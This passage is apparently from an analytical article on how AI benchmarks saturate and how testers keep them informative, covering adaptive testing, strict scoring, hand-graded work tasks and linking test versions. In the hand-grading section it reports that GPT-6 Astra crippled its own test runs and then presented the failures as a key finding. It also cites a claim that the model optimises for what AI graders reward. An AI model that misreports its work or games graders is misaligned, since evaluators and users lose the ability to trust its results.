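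Outsiders also find it harder to check a private test for mistakes, which are common. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in its latest reviews Epoch AI rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others. Private questions can also leak, because anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the questions there. Rotating the hidden questions, one of the measures that Akhtar and colleagues suggest, limits how long a leak remains useful.

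### Refreshed questions

Dynabench, a 2021 platform by Kiela and colleagues, was an early attempt to replace fixed tests with a continuing process. People wrote questions to fool a current model, other people checked the answers, and later rounds used stronger models. The questions therefore became harder as the models improved. But each round targeted the weaknesses of particular models, and scores from different rounds were not comparable.

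LiveBench regularly replaces its questions so that models benefit less from answers memorised in training, but the best models still score too close together to rank reliably. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 scored 83.4 and GPT-6 Astra 82.2, according to Journal du Net. With about 1,000 questions, the standard error of that 1.2-point gap is 1.7 points. On HLE, by contrast, the gap between the two models is more than five times its standard error. HLE's questions were fixed, but they were harder for both models and left more room for their scores to differ.

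Updates can also fix a benchmark's scoring. APEX-Agents tests work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Its maker, Mercor (2026), explains that models' approaches to the tasks had changed as the models advanced, and that version 1.1 no longer rewards noncommittal answers. Claude Fable 5.1 stayed in first place with 68.6%, but other rankings shifted. The new scores are probably a better guide to professional work, but comparing them with the old ones requires running the same models on both versions.

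### Choosing questions to suit the model

An adaptive test gives each model questions near its own level. It starts with an estimate of the model's capability, picks a question the model should answer correctly about half the time, updates the estimate and repeats. School and university admissions tests have used this method for decades. Fluid Benchmarking (2025) uses item response theory to apply it to language models.

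Adaptive testing can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. For questions with equal slopes, the information in an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. A question with p = 50% gives 8.6 times as much information as one with p = 97%, so 50 well-chosen questions can replace about 430 easy ones. An adaptive test can therefore cover a wide range of difficulty without losing precision at the top.

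Choosing questions by difficulty also helped in experiments by Hu and colleagues, although they selected the same fixed subset for all models. They chose questions using the points where Qwen3 models' answers changed from wrong to right. On average, these questions separated the models 17.9% better than those chosen by the best alternative method on each benchmark. The experiments used small models and relied on the Qwen3 family both to select the questions and to evaluate the selection.

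A question's apparent quality can depend heavily on the models used to measure it. On GSM8K, Hu and colleagues flagged 3.8% of questions for unexpected reversals between weaker and stronger models when they used only the Qwen2.5 family, but 28.1% when they used a mix of families. A selection of questions that works for one family may therefore work badly for another. Adaptive testing also can't supply questions harder than the hardest in its pool, so the test is saturated once a model solves those.

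### Ratings, profits and forecasts

Head-to-head ratings have no fixed maximum. Judges compare two models' work on the same task, and each win raises the winner's rating. Journal du Net reports that GPT-6 Astra has 1797 points and Claude Fable 5.1 has 1762 on a leaderboard for web development. Under the usual Elo formula, this 35-point gap means Astra should win 55% of their comparisons.

A better model can always get a higher rating if judges can see the improvement. When both models' websites meet the request, votes increasingly reflect taste, and differences in capability no longer widen the rating gap. Even a true win rate of 55% takes nearly 400 comparisons to distinguish from an even split. Ratings are also relative to the competing models, so measuring a long trend requires keeping older models in the comparisons.

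Simulated profit has a similar appeal. In Vending-Bench, for example, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, and its score is how much money it ends up with. But the simulation has a limited number of customers, so profit has a maximum, even if nobody knows what it is. A model may also earn more by exploiting an unrealistic rule than by running the business well.

Games have produced mixed results. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. The game has harder settings, so testers can raise the difficulty without writing a new test. Models still struggled to learn from experience in July, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which measures this skill with a complex board game.

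Forecasting contests avoid memorised answers because the events have not happened yet, but chance limits how well anyone can score. If an event has a 70% probability, nobody can do better on average than to forecast 70%. Imagine that one model always forecasts 70% for such events and another always forecasts 65%. Scored by the squared difference between forecast and outcome, they would need about 1,300 independent questions before the expected gap between them exceeded 1.96 standard errors. Forecasters can therefore become hard to distinguish while all of them still make many wrong predictions. Forecasts also can't be scored until the outcomes are known.

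### Humanity's First Exam

Requiring a model to succeed every time can also restore room for scores to improve. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, some with images. In one, the model sees a group of coffee mugs and must say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

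The researchers chose original questions that were simple to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising for a leading model to fail. They included a question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and each succeeded at least once in every family. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants, the five models' average fell to 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

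Much of this drop follows from arithmetic. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt gets four in a row right only 88.5% of the time, so the stricter score partly reflects the same error rate on a wider scale. But it also helps show whether the errors recur in the same families. A model that always failed the same 3% of families would score 97% by either measure. The best models succeeded at least once in every family, so their failures are lapses on tasks they can do. Such lapses matter to anyone who wants to use the models without checking every answer.

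Requiring a model to succeed on all four attempts at a task, rather than on a single attempt, delays saturation by eight to eleven months at the pace of progress on SWE-bench Verified, GSM8K and MATH. When errors are rare, the chance of at least one error in four attempts is about four times the chance in a single attempt, so the model's error rate has to halve about two more times to reach the same score.

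Tests that use images could stay informative for longer. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, and additional reasoning helped much less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found a larger weakness using 2,876 visual questions that people can solve. The strongest of eight models solved only 65.6% of them, even with three attempts at each. Since this scoring is lenient, the remaining room for improvement comes from the difficulty of the visual tasks.

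Strict scoring also magnifies mistakes in the test. If five of the 544 prompts had faulty answers and each was in a different family, fewer than 1% of prompts would make 3.7% of families impossible to pass. That is about half of the 7.6% gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and a perfect score.

Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its launch. Google is running a public contest until 15 December to collect everyday questions that current models get wrong. This should keep the exam difficult, but because the new questions are chosen for being ones that current models fail, a lower score on the next version would not show that models had become less reliable.

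### Rewording old questions and penalising serious mistakes

Stricter scoring can also make a saturated benchmark useful again. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on reworded questions from several older benchmarks. On GSM8K, the median accuracy was 93.8%, but a stricter measure of success across wordings gave 77.8%. The results also show that a single wording can make a model look better or worse than it is. The median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and it solved 64% of those it had originally missed once they were phrased differently.

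Workplace tests often give no credit for a task if the model makes one serious error. In version 5 of its index, Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a FrontierCode 2.0 task if the program fails any essential check, or for an AutomationBench-AA task if the model breaks a safety rule. IBTimes UK reports that Harvey's legal test gives zero on its main measure for a material factual error, such as an invented citation.

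These rules produce low scores at first but can make them rise quickly later. Suppose that a task has 20 independent requirements and that a model must meet all of them:

| Success on each requirement | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Scores on a benchmark of such tasks rise steeply as models improve. Models with low scores may already meet most requirements and need only to make fewer mistakes, even though their scores suggest they are far from doing the work. Publishing partial-credit scores alongside all-or-nothing scores shows this earlier progress and gives more warning of saturation.

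### Work that people grade by hand

Human graders can assess work that a program can't score. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees.

Each of these outputs would still need revision or rejection if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models. A report with an error like this could satisfy most criteria on a grading list, but nobody could use its conclusion.

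*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard in a second trial in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were about level on the ECI, as Zvi also notes in *AI #195*. The trial therefore suggests a difference between two leading models that the ECI, which combines many benchmarks, did not show.

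One possible explanation is that Astra is better at satisfying automated graders than at satisfying people. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. Another possibility is chance, because hand-graded trials are small. If a trial had 11 tasks, as in October, and the gap between the models had a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the standard error of the average gap would be about 9 points. A 17-point gap would then fall just short of statistical significance.

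Hand-graded tests can still saturate. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that models can already do keeps the test difficult but hides progress. Adding the chart task back at full marks would raise the average of a set of 11 tasks from 65% to about 68%.

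The Remote Labor Index has human judges compare AI work on freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, with a paid professional's. A project counts as automated only if they consider the AI's work at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Part of the gain came with a stronger harness. The odds of success rose about sevenfold, and two more such gains would take the score to 91%, so a benchmark can be closer to saturation than a score of 15.8% suggests.

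### GDPx: a low score with much headroom

Benchmarks on which models scored close to zero used to be easy to write. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, one speaker argues that writing one now takes more cleverness but is still possible. GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 1 November, supports this view. Its 206 tasks come from 14 specialised partners and cover 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and trading. The designers left out fields such as real estate because they expect frontier models to have less effect there.

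The best score on GDPx at its release was 12%, from Claude Opus 5.5. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that by 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. They say the benchmark's large headroom allows it to distinguish between future models.

A test needs more than headroom to separate strong models. On the logistic curve, the ratio of signal to noise is the same at 12% as at 88%, because few questions are near the models' level at either score. By the usual formula, the 2.9-point gap between Astra and Fable has a standard error of about 3.8 points. GDPx should separate strong models better as their scores approach the middle of the scale, so it will probably become more informative than it is now.

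Low scores on GDPx can also have causes other than lack of ability. Safety filters stop some models from attempting certain tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and the law and finance tasks normally give no partial credit. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that omits those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. The main ranking is a better guide to what customers can get from a model, and the second to its underlying capability. If a developer loosened its filters, a model's main score could rise even if its skills hadn't improved.

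### Unsolved research problems

Open problems seemed likely to outlast ordinary benchmarks for three reasons. Their answers can't leak because nobody has found them yet, their difficulty isn't limited by what the test writers know, and in mathematics a proof checker can verify many solutions.

In 2026 models began to solve open math problems quickly. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most resolved in any one year was four.

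This is strong evidence of progress in mathematics, and it does not depend on a benchmark's answer key. It is less useful as a scale, because the problems differ enormously in difficulty and nobody knows how hard one is until someone solves it. The number solved also depends on how many attempts developers pay for, and failed attempts usually go unreported. If the pace continued, the other 68 problems on the list would last about 13 months. If it slowed, the reason might be that the remaining problems are harder.

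Once the proof of a problem is public, later models may learn it in training, so a correct answer no longer shows that they could have found the proof themselves. Removing the proof from the training data would not fully fix this, because other papers soon explain and use its method.

Testing several models on the same new problems before anyone publishes the solutions keeps newer models from gaining an advantage by having read the answers. First Proof, a project that collects unsolved problems from mathematicians' research, makes such comparisons possible. If an older model solves 4 of 20 problems and a newer one solves 9, exposure to published solutions can't explain the difference.

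Retesting one of the models in the next round also shows whether the problems have become harder. Suppose the newer model solves only 5 of the next 20, while its successor solves 10. A chart of the best scores would rise only from 9 to 10, but the successor solved twice as many problems as its predecessor under the same conditions. With 20 problems a round, these numbers are very noisy, so the method needs large batches or many rounds.

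### Keeping questions and models in common

The same principle can link the versions of any benchmark. Rerunning a few models on each new version is the simplest method, but it works poorly when the models have different strengths. TRT Haber gives the scores of two models on three versions of the Artificial Analysis index from September:

| Version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
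| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2 | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

Fable lost 13 points over the two changes and Astra lost 8. An older model with 60 points on version 4.1.1 would get about 47 on version 4.3 if it resembled Fable, or 52 if it resembled Astra. Scoring more models, with a wider range of strengths, before and after each change would show which kinds of model that change favours.

Shared questions make it possible to compare models that never took the same complete version of a test. Suppose that two versions have 120 questions in common, on which an old model scores 40% and a new one 70%. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, the new model is 1.25 units more capable, with a standard error of about 0.27. If the new model scores 50% on the questions that are new in the second version, those questions are 0.85 units harder than the shared ones. Later models that take only the new questions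 can then be placed on the same scale.

The shared questions must cover the same skills as the whole test and remain neither too easy nor too hard for the models that link the versions. As models improve, the designers must replace the easiest of these questions, and each replacement adds some error. If each new version added an independent error of 0.27 units, four new versions would add about 0.54 units, or roughly a year of average progress on the ECI's original scale.

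Contamination distorts results more when it affects shared questions than when it affects the rest of a test. If the new model in the example had seen some of the shared questions and scored 80% on them instead of 70%, its lead over the old model would grow by 0.54 units. The new questions would also appear harder than they are, which would inflate the estimates for every later model placed on the scale through them. Shared questions are therefore the most important to keep private. Designers can also watch for a shared question that suddenly becomes easier relative to the others, and drop it from the link.

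Open-weight models are useful as reference models because anyone can rerun them years later from the same files, whereas companies change or withdraw the models on their servers. But open-weight models usually trail the frontier, and they would eventually score near zero on the hardest new questions. Each version of a test therefore needs some long-standing reference models and some recent ones with middling scores on both the old and the new questions, all run with the same harness and budget.
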